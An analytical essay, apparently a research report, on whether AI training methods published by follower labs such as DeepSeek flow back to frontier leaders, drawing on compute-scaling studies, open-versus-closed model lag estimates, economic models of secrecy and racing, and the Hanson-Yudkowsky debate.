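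- *b* log₁₀ *C* is the effect of scale, where *C* is the training compute, estimated by the usual rule of six operations per parameter per token.
- *p* is the period effect, which is the same for every model released in one of three periods of about nine to twelve months. They interpret it as shared progress.
- *d* is the developer effect, which is the same for all of a company's models. They interpret it as private advantage, or "secret sauce". Ten major developers have their own effects, and the rest form three groups by size.
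- *e* is whatever remains, and is specific to one model.

The letter *a* is a constant, and *b*, which is 0.789, is the increase in log-odds from using ten times as much compute. The effect of the last period, relative to the first, is 0.692, the same as multiplying compute by 10^(0.692/0.789), or 7.5. Labs in early 2023 therefore needed 7.5 times as much compute as labs in late 2024 to reach a given score.

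### What the study found

Scale explains 32% of the variation in scores across all 809 models and 45% among the major developers' models. Developer effects explain 14% to 34%, depending on the sample, and shared progress explains only 3% to 10%. Most of the rest is specific to individual models. Mertens and colleagues calculated these shares by adding the factors to the equation in every possible order and averaging how much each one improved the fit.

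Shared progress can be equivalent to 7.5 times the computing power and still explain little of the variation between models, because the share a factor explains depends on how much models differ in it. If every lab adopted the same improvement on the same day, all later models would be better, but the effect would show up only in comparisons with earlier models. Computing power, by contrast, varies widely between models of any date. Those at the 95th percentile used 1,321 times as much as those at the 5th. The small share explained by shared progress therefore does not mean that it did little for the average model.

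At the frontier, scale mattered most. The best model in the first period, Meta's Llama 2 70B, scored 30.2%. The best in the last period, OpenAI's GPT-4.5, scored 84.6% and used about 5,000 times as much training compute. The score rose by 2.5 in log-odds. Scale alone would have added 2.9, shared progress 0.7, and OpenAI's advantage over Meta 0.3. The model-specific term subtracted 1.3, because Llama 2 did better than the equation predicts and GPT-4.5 did worse.

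Mertens and colleagues also report that scale's share of the top model's performance rose from 77% to 88%. These percentages are less meaningful than the changes in log-odds because they depend on the baseline from which scale's contribution is measured. The published coefficients reproduce both percentages if the baseline is a tiny model trained with about 10¹⁸ operations. A larger baseline model would give lower shares.

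The 7.5-fold figure depends heavily on the choice of models. The same calculation gives 2.2 for the 122 models from major developers and 51 for the larger half of those models. In the full sample, all of the shared gain came between the first period and the second, which ended in June 2024. The estimate did not rise further in the third period, when DeepSeek published its V3 report. However, the data end three months after the report appeared, too soon for most other labs to have trained a large model with its methods, so the lack of a rise is not evidence against the report's influence.

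### Estimated and miscounted compute

OpenAI has not published GPT-4.5's size, so Mertens and colleagues took it from LifeArchitect.ai, a website with rough estimates, as they did for 15 other models. The resulting figure of about 4 × 10²⁷ operations is probably too high, because it is eight times Epoch AI's speculative estimate for xAI's Grok 4, which came out more than four months later. But even if GPT-4.5 used a tenth as many operations, and the coefficients stayed the same, scale would still account for 2.1 of the 2.5 points of improvement.

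As a check, Mertens and colleagues repeated the analysis without the 16 estimated models. DeepSeek-V3 then became the best model, with 73.2%, and they again concluded that scale had contributed most to progress at the top. That conclusion rests on what looks like a mistake in V3's training compute. They put it at 10²⁵·⁸ operations, which is what the rule gives for all 671 billion parameters. Counting only the 37 billion used for each token gives about 3.3 × 10²⁴, 18 times lower. With their figure, scale explains 1.5 points of V3's 1.8-point log-odds improvement over Llama 2. With the lower figure and the same coefficients, it explains about 0.5.

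By their count, V3 also took more computing power than Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, for which Meta reported 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations. But *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) compares chip time and finds that Llama took 30.84 million hours on H100 chips, 11 times as many as V3 took on H800s, for comparable or worse performance. The paper attributes the difference to DeepSeek's compressed attention, mixture of experts and low-precision training.

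If Mertens and colleagues counted other mixture-of-experts models in the same way, much of this design's benefit appears as scale in their equation. That would hide one of the followers' best-documented contributions and understate both shared progress and DeepSeek's own efficiency.

### What the developer effects include

The developer effects are large. Microsoft needed 60.5 times less computing power than small developers to reach the same score, and DeepSeek needed 2.3 times less. But a company can keep an advantage for years without a secret method. For example, Microsoft trained its small Phi models partly on textbook-like material written by larger models, and described this in its reports. The equation includes the computing power that went into Phi, but not the computing power that went into the models that wrote this material.

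Nvidia's effect, about as large as Microsoft's, has a similar explanation. Nvidia's Minitron 4B was the smallest model from a major developer to score 15%, and it used a fiftieth of the compute of the first model to do so. Nvidia made it by cutting down a 15-billion-parameter model and retraining the result to imitate the original. The compute figure matches this retraining alone and leaves out the compute used to train the larger model. Nvidia also published the method, so the term "secret sauce" doesn't fit this advantage well.

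The estimates for the frontier leaders are too uncertain to be useful. OpenAI's estimated effect is equivalent to about ten times the computing power and Anthropic's to about nine, but neither is statistically distinguishable from no advantage. The 95% range for OpenAI runs from 0.2 to more than 500 times. DeepSeek's estimate of 2.3 times is also not distinguishable from no advantage, and the miscount probably lowers it.

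The comparison group causes another difficulty. Most entries come from a public leaderboard of open-weight models, where 770 of the entries are built on 211 base models. Many small developers took a model from a company such as Meta and trained it a little further. Their models inherit the original model's efficiency, which makes the small developers look better and the major developers' advantages look smaller.

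The period effects cannot show who had an idea first. A 7.5-fold shared gain could have come from followers learning from leaders, leaders learning from followers, or both learning from universities. Several labs could also have found the same methods independently, or trained more on material resembling the test. If OpenAI had adopted a DeepSeek method that few others used, the benefit would appear in the term for individual models, along with everything else the equation doesn't explain. That term is large, since even among models from the same company and period, those at the 90th percentile turned computing power into scores 41 times as efficiently as those at the 10th.

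A better test of flow-back would be to check whether private advantages shrink after a follower publishes a method. Mertens and colleagues had too few models to estimate how each company's advantage changed over time. They also excluded ten reasoning models, including OpenAI's o1, because they could not measure the computing power these models use while answering. The study therefore provides no evidence about GRPO and its successors, the methods that followers published in the most detail.

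### Gains that grow with scale

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), again including Thompson, investigated which changes had made training more efficient between 2012 and 2023, a gain that an earlier study had estimated at 22,000 times. They looked for methods that save a larger share of the computing power in larger training runs, and so favour the leaders.

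They describe the benefit of a new method with a function *f*(*C*). If the old method reaches some level of performance with compute *C*, the new one reaches it with *C*/*f*(*C*). When *f* is constant, the method saves the same fraction of compute at every scale. When *f* rises with *C*, labs with more compute save a larger fraction.

To measure *f*, Gundlach and colleagues trained small models with and without each change. For most changes to the transformer since 2017, such as better ways of encoding position, *f* hardly depended on size, and together the changes they tested were worth less than a factor of ten. But the transformer's own advantage over the LSTM, the older type of network it replaced, grew as the target got harder. The transformer needed 7.9 times less compute to reach an easy target and 29 times less to reach a harder one. Extrapolating to the training runs of 2023, they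 put the gain at 352-fold.

Gundlach and colleagues calculated a further 3.7-fold gain from DeepMind's 2022 correction to an OpenAI rule for dividing computing power between a larger model and more training text. On a logarithmic scale, these two changes, both from organizations that are now frontier leaders, account for 88% of the 3,360-fold total gain that the researchers could explain.

A method that works better with more compute can widen a leader's advantage even when everyone has it. For example, if a follower publishes a method that doubles its own efficiency, and the gain grows by 30% with every tenfold increase in compute, a leader with ten times the follower's compute gets a 2.6-fold gain. The leader's advantage in effective compute then grows from tenfold to thirteenfold.

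Such methods are also hard for a small lab to recognise. Gundlach and colleagues point out that their gains may look modest in small tests, and that some could make small models worse. A follower might therefore publish an idea without knowing its full value, and a leader with enough chips to test it at a larger scale might be the first to discover that value.

But the study doesn't establish that any follower's method works like this. It did not test mixtures of experts, and assumed from earlier research that they double efficiency at every size. It suggests that increasing the number of experts, and reinforcement learning, might have effects that grow with scale. The largest model tested had only 29 million parameters, so the 352-fold figure is an extrapolation over several orders of magnitude. Mertens and colleagues tested whether extra compute had become more valuable in later periods,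 as it would if the new methods favoured large runs. Their estimates suggested that it had, but were not statistically significant.

### How far open models trail

Researchers have also measured how long the best open-weight models take to match the best closed ones. Most of the top open models come from followers, so this lag is a fair measure of how far followers are behind leaders.

Epoch AI's estimate uses its Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. For each day from January 1 to May 28, 2026, Epoch AI took the best open model and measured the time since the latest date on which the best closed model was not significantly better. The average lag was four months, or 8 points on the index, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The rule for catching up is lenient, because an open model only has to come out ahead in 5% of simulated versions of the data. When Epoch AI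 required the open model's estimated score to be higher, the lag was six months.

In October 2025, Epoch AI found an average lag of three months and 7 points for the period since January 2023. The gap may not have grown since then, because the 90% confidence interval for the newer estimate runs from 7 to 11 points.

*DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), DeepSeek's December 2025 report, states that the gap between open and closed models "appears to be widening". DeepSeek blames inefficient attention, too little computing power for training after the pretraining stage, and weak performance as agents. To address these problems, it introduced sparse attention, raised its spending on later training to more than 10% of the pretraining cost, and built over 1,800 artificial environments for agents to practise in. The explanation is convenient for a report that presents a remedy for each problem, but it is also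 informative because it attributes much of the gap to a shortage of computing power and training tasks rather than a lack of secret methods.

Four months later, *DeepSeek-V4* put DeepSeek's lag at about three to six months, based on reasoning benchmarks on which V4-Pro did slightly worse than GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested the same model and found a lag of about eight months. CAISI judged that the benchmarks DeepSeek chose to report implied a lag of only two months.

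CAISI estimates each model's ability and each task's difficulty, assuming that the chance of success depends on the difference between them. It chose its tests before seeing the results and included some that are not public. On a public set of competition maths problems, V4-Pro scored 97% and Anthropic's Opus 4.6 scored 92%. On a private test of rewriting programs in another language, V4-Pro scored 44% and Opus 60%. Developers can tune a model for public tests, deliberately or not, so the longer estimate of the lag is probably closer to the truth for unfamiliar work.

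Several newer estimates cover other models and narrower skills. CAISI (2026) assessed Zhipu's GLM-5.2. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured the lag in cyber skills, as did Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* for Epoch AI. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a result on reasoning about furniture assembly. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compares the length of tasks that models can complete. The table lists these with the earlier figures and Raschka's from December.

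| Source | Date | Measure | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Oct 2025 | Capabilities Index, average since 2023 | 3 months |
| *DeepSeek-V4* | Apr 2026 | Reasoning benchmarks | 3–6 months |
| CAISI | May 2026 | DeepSeek-V4-Pro, five subject areas | 8 months |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | Capabilities Index, average for 2026 | 4 months (6 by the stricter rule) |
| CAISI | Jul 2026 | GLM-5.2, overall | About 6 months |
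| AISI | Jul 2026 | Cyber skills | 4–7 months |
| Mozilla | Sep 2026 | Length of tasks | 4.4 months |
| Epoch AI | Sep 2026 | Furniture assembly | 7 months |
| Barry | Oct 2026 | Cyber skills | 6–7 months |
| Raschka | Dec 2026 | Public index, Kimi K3.1 Pro | 3 months |

These figures show no clear trend, partly because the results depend so much on the choice of test. AISI, one of the few to have made a like-for-like comparison, found that the lag in cyber skills had shrunk from an earlier six to ten months. Mozilla, which advocates open models, fitted trends in which task length doubles every 3.9 months for open models and every 5.5 months for closed ones. If both trends continued, open models would catch up in about eleven months, but short trends like these often change with the next release.

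The other estimates, like Raschka's, miss any unreleased models. A lag in months is also a poor measure of usefulness. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that nobody did economically valuable work with DeepSeek's R1, although it came out when the gap looked small. They think GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding tasks that made Anthropic's revenue grow.

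### Why a steady lag fits both a pool and a ladder

In an April 2026 essay, Epoch AI described the distance between open models and the frontier as a "constant-ish lag". A steady lag can arise whether or not labs share their methods, so it does not prove that methods spread within months.

Suppose first that the labs share all their methods and that the leader has *R* times the follower's computing power. If effective compute grows *g*-fold a year at both labs, the follower needs log *R* / log *g* years to reach the leader's present level. Gundlach and colleagues cite estimates that training compute grew 4.1-fold a year and efficiency 2.8-fold, which multiply to a *g* of about 12. A tenfold gap in computing power then produces a constant lag of about 11 months. That is longer than the measured lags, but followers can also train on the leaders' outputs. Epoch AI guesses that such distillation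 narrows the gap in effective compute severalfold. A threefold narrowing would reduce the lag to about six months.

Now suppose the labs have equal computing power, but the leader finds a valuable method every few months and keeps it secret. If followers need six months to work out each one, they are always about six months behind. This lag is the same as in the shared pool, but it has a different cause.

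The lag is an even poorer guide to flow-back, because a leader that adopts a follower's method moves further ahead. A steady lag could mean that leaders take nothing from followers, or that they keep absorbing followers' improvements, so the followers never gain ground. Mozilla observes that the gap "resets every release cycle", which would happen in either case.

Whether the gap appears to close also depends on how capability is measured. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) compares a leader whose spending on compute grows exponentially with a developer on a fixed budget. It assumes that both benefit equally from better methods and chips, as if all such progress were shared. The paper proves that the gap eventually disappears on any measure with a ceiling, such as the percentage of tasks a model gets right. On a measure without a ceiling, such as the length of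 task a model can complete, the gap usually persists. It disappears only if the measure grows more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of compute.

Comparing models trained with similar compute is more revealing because it removes the leader's advantage in chips. Epoch AI's data include such a pair, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and a Qwen3 model that Alibaba released eleven days earlier, in July 2025. Both took just under 5 × 10²⁴ operations to train. Qwen3 scored 145.8 on the Capabilities Index and gpt-oss scored 140.8, with overlapping margins of error. GPT-5, released two days after gpt-oss, scored 150.0 with an estimated 14 times as much compute as Qwen3. Three months after Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek's updated R1 matched its score with about an eighth of the estimated training compute.

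These comparisons show no sign that the leaders got more from each unit of training compute in 2025, which favours the shared pool. The evidence is weak because OpenAI may have kept its best methods out of gpt-oss, Epoch AI calls its compute estimate for GPT-5 speculative, and followers tend to do better on public tests than on private ones. Training compute also leaves out what a follower gained by learning from a leader's outputs. A stronger test would use private benchmarks and the actual training compute of the leaders' flagship models, which the leaders have not disclosed.

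## Theory and contest data on pooled and private knowledge

A published method can widen a leader's advantage, narrow it or leave it unchanged, depending on what the leader already knows. In the earlier example, a leader has ten units of hardware and a follower has one. The follower discovers a method that triples efficiency, then publishes it. The table shows each lab's effective compute (hardware times efficiency) at each stage.

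| The leader... | Before the discovery | After the discovery | After publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| adopts the method | 10 against 1 | 10 against 3 | 30 against 3 |
| already had it | 30 against 1 | 30 against 3 | 30 against 3 |
| cannot use it | 10 against 1 | 10 against 3 | 10 against 3 |

The follower gains from the discovery whether or not it publishes. Publication matters here only if the leader adopts the method, in which case the follower loses the ground it had made up. If effective compute grows about twelvefold a year, as Gundlach and colleagues' figures imply, a leader with 10 units of it is about six months ahead of a follower with 3. Adopting the method moves the leader forward about five months and restores its original lead of about eleven.

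The final numbers are 30 against 3 whether the leader adopted the follower's published method or had already discovered it privately. Only a rise in the leader's efficiency after the follower published would distinguish the two cases.

A constant tenfold gap in effective compute can look smaller in test scores as models improve. Fogelson and colleagues estimate that halving a model's error rate takes roughly 90 times as much training compute. By that rule, a follower with a tenth of the leader's effective compute makes about 1.4 times as many errors. If the leader gets 10% of tasks wrong, the follower gets 14% wrong, a gap of four points. If the leader's error rate later falls to 1%, the follower's would be 1.4%, a gap of 0.4 points.

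### How one-way publication preserves a private lead

The leader can read everything the followers publish and add its own secrets. To see what this does to its advantage, split each lab's efficiency into a public part *P*, which both labs can use, and a secret part *S*. The leader's advantage is then

(10 × *P* × *S*_leader) / (1 × *P* × *S*_follower) = 10 × *S*_leader / *S*_follower

The public part cancels out. If the follower publishes everything, its secret part is 1 and the leader's advantage is 10 × *S*_leader, however much the public stock grows. Publication can therefore make every lab more capable each year without removing the leader's private advantage.

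A follower does reduce that advantage if it independently finds one of the leader's secrets. In the table's middle case, this cuts the gap from thirtyfold to tenfold. If the follower then publishes the method, other followers can catch up by the same amount. Publications narrow the leader's advantage only when the leader learns nothing from them. If the leader learns a new method from a follower's publication, it regains the advantage that the follower's discovery had reduced.

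The leader's private lead depends on how fast it makes discoveries and how long they stay secret. Suppose its own research doubles its efficiency every year. If followers learn each secret after six months, the leader's efficiency gain from secrets settles at 1.4 times and its total advantage at fourteenfold. If secrets last a year, the total advantage settles at twentyfold. If they never leak, it grows to twentyfold after one year, fortyfold after two and eightyfold after three. The shared pool and the ladder are the extreme cases, in which secrets leak immediately or never.

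Followers can still gain a great deal from pooling their work. Suppose six followers have one unit of hardware each, and each finds a different method that raises efficiency 1.2-fold. A follower that works alone has 1.2 units of effective compute. If all six publish and use one another's methods, each has about three units, because 1.2 to the sixth power is about 3. A leader with 10 units of hardware that adopts all six methods goes from 10 to about 30 units of effective compute, so its advantage over each follower rises only from 8.3-fold to tenfold. This assumes that the gains multiply, which they may not if two methods remove the same waste.

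### Copying in both directions

In its April 2026 essay, Epoch AI doubted that labs with little computing power could keep up by copying the leaders, partly because the leaders can copy them too. It noted that large labs still follow the academic literature, and that researchers move to richer labs as well as away from them. OpenAI and Anthropic pay junior researchers about twice as much as DeepSeek does, even after adjusting for the cost of living.

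Copying can be quick. A small team of academics came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's program for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release. Several labs released reasoning models within months of OpenAI's o1. Epoch AI compares this to the four-minute mile, because labs put more effort into something once another lab has shown it is possible. But even a lab that understood a new model's methods on the day of its release might still need three months to train its own version, and the leader would keep advancing during that time.

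A leader can read a follower's technical report, while a follower usually has to reconstruct the leader's method from hints. The essay understates this difference. It strengthens the case that followers will not close the gap by copying, though distillation weakens that case because it mostly helps followers.

MiniMax and Zhipu use much more computing power on experiments than on final training runs. Epoch AI concludes from this that borrowed knowledge does not let them skip the experiments. This part of the argument is weaker, because the compute figures don't show what the experiments were for. The labs may have been looking for new methods, as MiniMax was when it developed CISPO, rather than checking borrowed ones.

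### Collective invention and the skill to use it

"Collective Invention" (1983), by the economic historian Robert Allen, describes how ironmakers in the Cleveland district of north-east England improved their blast furnaces from the 1850s to the 1870s. Firms told one another their furnaces' height, temperature and fuel use, and engineers published the results. Each firm could use this evidence to build its next furnace a little taller or hotter. The typical height of new furnaces rose from about 50 feet to 80 feet or more, and fuel use fell, though no single firm had planned all the improvements.

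GRPO improved in much the same way, as one follower after another revised it. But Allen's ironmakers learned mainly from furnaces they were building anyway, so the district's firms learned faster when they invested more. In AI, the leaders invest the most and keep most of what they learn to themselves. The public pool therefore lacks the results of many of the largest experiments, which followers can least afford to repeat.

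Publication also doesn't make a method usable by everyone. In "Absorptive Capacity" (1990), Wesley Cohen and Daniel Levinthal defined the term as a firm's ability to recognise the value of outside knowledge, take it in and apply it. They argued that this ability depends largely on what the firm already knows. A firm's own research therefore both produces discoveries and helps it understand other people's.

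Zhipu's repair of MLA is a good example, because a less skilled team might have seen the poor first results and concluded that MLA did not work. A leader in the "cannot use" row may therefore be there only until someone at the lab works out what went wrong.

The leaders also have an advantage in testing. In the worked example, if a fair test of a new method takes 0.1 units of hardware, it uses 10% of the follower's capacity but only 1% of the leader's. The leader can therefore test ten times as many published ideas with the same share of its hardware. But absorptive capacity is specific to a field and even to a set of tools. Google's engineers may know more about large-scale training than DeepSeek's and still get little from code written for Nvidia chips.

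Leaders may also gain less from a paper than its inventors did, because they already have good methods. If the leader starts at 10 and the follower at 1, a method that improves the follower threefold but the leader only 1.5-fold brings them to 15 and 3. The gap shrinks from tenfold to fivefold even though the leader adopted the method.

### Hanson and Yudkowsky on whether ideas leak

In late 2008, the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in blog posts about whether advances in AI would spread through an industry or accumulate in one project. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects those posts. Yudkowsky thought that a single AI could improve itself so quickly that it would leave everyone else behind. Hanson expected many AI developers to advance together, even if they advanced very fast.

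Hanson began by listing the conditions that determine how far the best competitor in an industry leads the others. The lead is smaller when information leaks, because rivals copy whatever works best, and when shared standards help them understand what has leaked. It is larger when quality depends on a few crucial choices, or when winning once makes it easier to win again. He thought leakier information was the main reason farming and industry produced less lopsided outcomes than the origin of life, after which one form of life seems to have eliminated every other.

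Hanson's main historical example was Douglas Engelbart, whose team introduced the computer mouse and a working hypertext system in the 1960s. Engelbart understood unusually early that computer tools could help people build better computer tools. Yet his team never got far ahead of everyone else, even at improving its own tools. Hanson concluded that most tools need thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users.

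Yudkowsky replied that AI programs were too different to share much. Researchers in 2008 exchanged data, but hardly ever what a program had learned from the data, because each program represented its knowledge differently. An AI that improved its own code would likewise find the change hard to sell to an AI with different code. General algorithms could spread more easily, but only a few ever came into wide use. The gains from self-improvement would therefore mostly stay in the system that made them.

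Hanson answered that most technologies start in many incompatible forms and then settle on a standard, after which developers can share improvements. He thought the disagreement was about how powerful insights into a system's basic design are, and how quickly one project could find them. Twenty insights that each doubled a system's effectiveness would make it about a million times as effective, but he considered even that far too little for one project to take over the world.

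In the 2013 report *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky used two comparisons to explain why leaks matter so much. The most advanced economy does not keep pulling away from the rest, because its knowledge crosses borders and poorer countries can import it cheaply. Human ancestors did pull away from chimpanzees, because their genetic improvements never entered the chimpanzee gene pool. He still expected one project to win, but wrote that the faster progress of open-source chess programs, which shared algorithms, had moved him significantly towards taking Hanson's scenario seriously.

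Hanson was right about standards, since the transformer became one and labs now reuse each other's attention layers. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a later review of the predictions each man made along the way, judges that Hanson probably did a little better. But he also dismissed as "pure fantasy" the idea that feeding raw data into the right architecture could produce human-level intelligence. That claim has aged badly, since today's models learn most of what they know from huge amounts of ordinary text.

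The present industry also has few leading projects and a great deal of unpublished research, as in the scenario where one project wins. Common designs make an idea easy to use once a lab knows it, but secrecy can delay when the lab learns of it.

### Contests with visible and hidden solutions

Contests can be used to measure how hiding the best solution affects progress. *Universal Dynamics of Punctuated Progress* (Yin and Wang, 2026) analyses 6.8 million attempts at about 6,700 tasks, ranging from superconductors and protein structures to machine learning and Formula 1 racing. Its evidence on disclosure comes from 19 programming contests on problems that are very hard to solve exactly. Participants in the earlier contests could see and build on one another's programs from the start, but in later ones the organisers hid the programs for the first two days. The open phases produced about 2.3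 times as many new records as the hidden phases over the same length of time.

Yin and Wang explain this with a simple model in which each attempt either starts from scratch or changes one component of the best solution so far. When all attempts start from scratch, the number of records grows only with the logarithm of the number of attempts, so a thousand attempts produce about seven records. Refining the best solution produces records much faster, but only people who can see that solution can refine it. After *n* attempts, the chance that their next attempt sets a record is roughly proportional to 1/ln *n*, while for everyone else it is proportional to 1/*n*. Between the 100th attempt and the 10,000th, the chance halves for people who can see the best solution and falls to a hundredth of what it was for everyone else.

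Results from data-science contests with hidden solutions fit this prediction. Record holders kept setting new records at a nearly constant rate, while the rate for other participants fell almost in proportion to 1/*n*. Access to the best solution probably explains part of the difference, but record holders may also be more skilled or work harder.

The figure of 2.3 needs similar care because it counts records regardless of size. When everyone can copy the best program, someone can set a record with a tiny change, so the figure may overstate how much progress sped up. Also, the hidden phase came first in the later contests, so participants could combine two days of separate work when it ended, which would cause a burst of records. Yin and Wang partly deal with this by also comparing the hidden phases with the same period in the fully open contests.

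They suggest that the pattern applies to AI labs, where those with the best private models can keep refining them while others have to beat models they cannot inspect. They did not test this on labs. One important difference is that everyone in the open contests disclosed their work, including whoever was winning, whereas in AI mostly the followers do. A leader has little reason to refine a follower's whole model, which is usually worse than its own, but it can take one good component, such as an attention design. The contest model leaves this out because its new components are drawn at random rather than taken from a rival's solution. Participants could also copy a program in seconds, while a lab may need months and a lot of hardware to copy a rival's work.

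We therefore can't use the contest results to estimate how much AI progress gains from the followers' publications. The results are better evidence about the leaders' secrecy, which seems to slow overall progress while giving the current leader a growing advantage.

### If every lab published at once

Openness could also change how much effort labs put into racing. The economist Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, modelled three equal labs while AI increasingly automates AI research. Each lab chooses what share of its computing power to use for making its models more capable. Faster research improves a lab's chance of winning a commercial prize, but it also raises the risk of a catastrophe that would destroy the value of all three labs.

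A lab accepts another month of delay only if the delay reduces that risk by enough. The required reduction for a racing lab is

*Nr* + *κ*(*N* − 1)*π* = 3 × 0.25% + 7.5% × 2 × 0.5 = 8.25% a month

Here *N* is the number of labs, *r* is the monthly rate at which they discount future profits, *κ* measures how much a head start improves the odds of winning, and *π* is the prize's share of everything the labs stand to gain. The first term contains *N* because each lab counts only a third of the risk it creates. If the labs instead chose a common pace to maximise their joint profits, they would accept the delay if it reduced the risk by as little as *r*, or 0.25%.

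In Gan's main example, racing labs get through the period in 18 months with a 75% chance of catastrophe, while labs that keep a common pace take 69 months with a 6% chance. These numbers illustrate the model and are not forecasts. The 18-month and 75% figures come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group.

Gan then proves that if every lab published all its capability findings immediately, labs would choose the slower pace without any agreement. No lab could get ahead of the others, so speed would not help it win the prize. Each lab's research would also move one shared frontier, which changes the arrival date and the total risk in the same proportion. A lab would then weigh the risk against the benefit of speed just as the whole group would.

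Gan acknowledges that real publication is very different from the model. Labs publish late and keep some research private, and foreign rivals, which the model leaves out, can read whatever a lab publishes. The current one-way flow does not meet the main condition, because the leaders can use the followers' findings and still get ahead with their own.

Gan's open case also assumes that the labs are equal, so they all reach each level of capability together. But a lab with ten times as much hardware would keep its eleven-month lead even if everyone shared every method. It could still win the prize by moving faster, so publishing methods alone would not end the race.

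Gan's result is compatible with the contest data, in which openness sped up progress. Yin and Wang measured how quickly people set records when they could use one another's work, while Gan asked how much research labs would choose to do. Gan's model also leaves out the benefit seen in the contests. Its shared frontier advances with the labs' average research effort, so three labs that pool their work advance no faster than one lab working alone if each puts in the same effort. If pooling made research more productive, the same effort would bring dangerous capabilities sooner.

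### AI researchers inside the leading labs

Leading labs can run more copies of the best models than anyone else and use them to do research. In April 2026, Epoch AI described the resulting gains as perhaps noticeable but not game-changing, and expected that to change within a few years. It warned that the capability gap could then widen even if the gap in computing power stayed the same.

If AI speeds up research, the effect on private leads depends on how long secrets last. Suppose again that the leader's own research doubles its efficiency every year and its secrets last six months, for a total advantage of fourteenfold. If AI makes its research three times as fast, its efficiency grows eightfold a year, and six months of secrets multiply its advantage by 2.8 instead of 1.4. The total advantage rises to twenty-eightfold, even though secrets still last six months. To keep it at fourteenfold,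 followers would have to learn each secret within two months.

In 2013, Yudkowsky described the extreme case of this reasoning, in which an AI's improvements help it improve further so quickly that a project only seven days ahead could gain an overwhelming advantage. That project could win even in an industry that shared almost everything, because its rivals would not have time to use what they learned.

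Gan's less extreme scenario has the same feature. Over its 18 months, research becomes ten times as fast for the same computing power, and labs cover about half of the capability range in the last three months. A lab that follows the leader's path three months behind trails by about 4% of the range when the leader is three months into the period, and by half when the leader finishes. A steady lag of a few months, like the one researchers have measured between open and closed models, could therefore become much more important without getting longer.

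Automation could also increase flow-back. A leader's AI systems could read every paper and code release from the followers, run the experiments and keep whatever worked, so fewer good ideas would go unnoticed. The followers would get less in return if the leaders reserved their strongest models for internal use, as Epoch AI suggests they might, because followers can't distil models they can't access. Much of what AI systems discover may also be hard to copy. For example, the code that GPT-5.6 Sol rewrote for OpenAI presumably works best on OpenAI's machines. Yudkowsky expected improvements to stay local because AI designs would differ, but differences between companies' software and hardware could also keep them local.

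Automated research may run into limits that faster thinking does not remove. Yudkowsky himself observed that doubling the speed of every astronomer would mostly make them twice as frustrated about telescope time. AI researchers could similarly be left waiting for chips to run their experiments. Gan assumes diminishing returns of this kind, where quadrupling research compute only doubles the pace.

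Followers will also have AI researchers, which they can use to work out what the leaders have done. If automation tripled the leader's rate of discovery but also cut the lifetime of its secrets from six months to two, its advantage would stay at fourteenfold. Private leads grow only if AI helps the leaders discover methods more than it helps the followers rediscover them. By Gan's rule, ten times as much research compute makes research about 3.2 times as fast, and the leaders would also have better models to run on it.

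## Company and government decisions on continued publication

Research flows back to the leaders only while followers keep publishing. A follower that publishes a good method weakens its own competitive position if the leaders adopt it. DeepSeek, Zhipu and others have published anyway, for reasons that may not last. The Chinese and US governments have also begun to regulate parts of this exchange of research.

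### Why followers publish

DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, gave his reasons for publishing in a July 2024 interview with a Chinese technology outlet (available in English as ChinaTalk's *Deepseek*). The interviewer asked whether rivals would quickly copy MLA, which DeepSeek had released two months earlier. Liang answered that secrecy protects a company only for a while, and that DeepSeek's real advantage was a team that kept learning how to innovate. He said the company lost nothing by publishing, and that researchers take pride in seeing others follow their work.

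Liang added that open work earns a company respect and makes its culture attractive, which should help it recruit. He said everyone on the V2 team worked in China, and many were recent graduates or doctoral students. MLA began as one young researcher's own idea, and a team spent months getting it to work. The V2 paper brought the team recognition abroad. Andrew Carr, who had worked at OpenAI, used its training setup for his own models, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, praised DeepSeek's researchers. So at least one leader of a top lab was paying attention to DeepSeek before V3.

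A follower loses little by publishing if the leaders already have something better. Liang seems to have believed they did. He estimated that China's best labs needed about four times as much computing power as the best foreign labs to get the same result, twice as much because of model design and training, and twice again because they used data less efficiently. He also pointed out that copying takes time and money even when there are no secrets. If the leaders lacked MLA and adopted it, DeepSeek lost more by publishing than he acknowledged.

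Liang wanted other companies to build products on DeepSeek's models while DeepSeek concentrated on research. He admired the community of engineers around Nvidia and thought Chinese chips suffered because they lacked one. Outsiders also improve what DeepSeek publishes, as Zhipu did with MLA and sparse attention.

It is less obvious how a company can earn money from models it gives away. According to leaked minutes examined in ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis*, Liang told investors that business customers brought in the most revenue, apparently hundreds of millions of dollars this year. OODA Loop's *DeepSeek’s Liang Wenfeng Breaks His Silence* dates the meeting to May 20, 2026. DeepSeek's licence lets anyone run its models for free, so these customers must be paying DeepSeek to run the models for them. In February 2025, DeepSeek calculated that a day's traffic would bring in $562,027 at R1's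 full prices, 545% more than the roughly $87,000 it cost to serve. Actual income was lower because many users paid less or nothing.

Other companies can sell access to DeepSeek's models, so DeepSeek has to run them more cheaply than they do. In October 2026, it gave away part of that cost advantage by releasing its DeepInfer software. Brand and Lambert (2026), in *Latest open artifacts (#25)*, cite estimates that DeepInfer lets DeepSeek keep up to 90% of its token revenue as gross profit. They expect other hosts to adopt the software quickly and either cut prices or earn more.

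Cheap open models also put pressure on the prices of closed ones. Liang denied that this was his aim. DeepSeek charged one yuan per million tokens for V2, a seventieth of the price of GPT-4 Turbo, and he said the price war that followed in China surprised him. By 2026 he seems to have embraced the effect. ChinaTalk reports that he expected China to drive down the price of intelligence as it had the price of manufactured goods.

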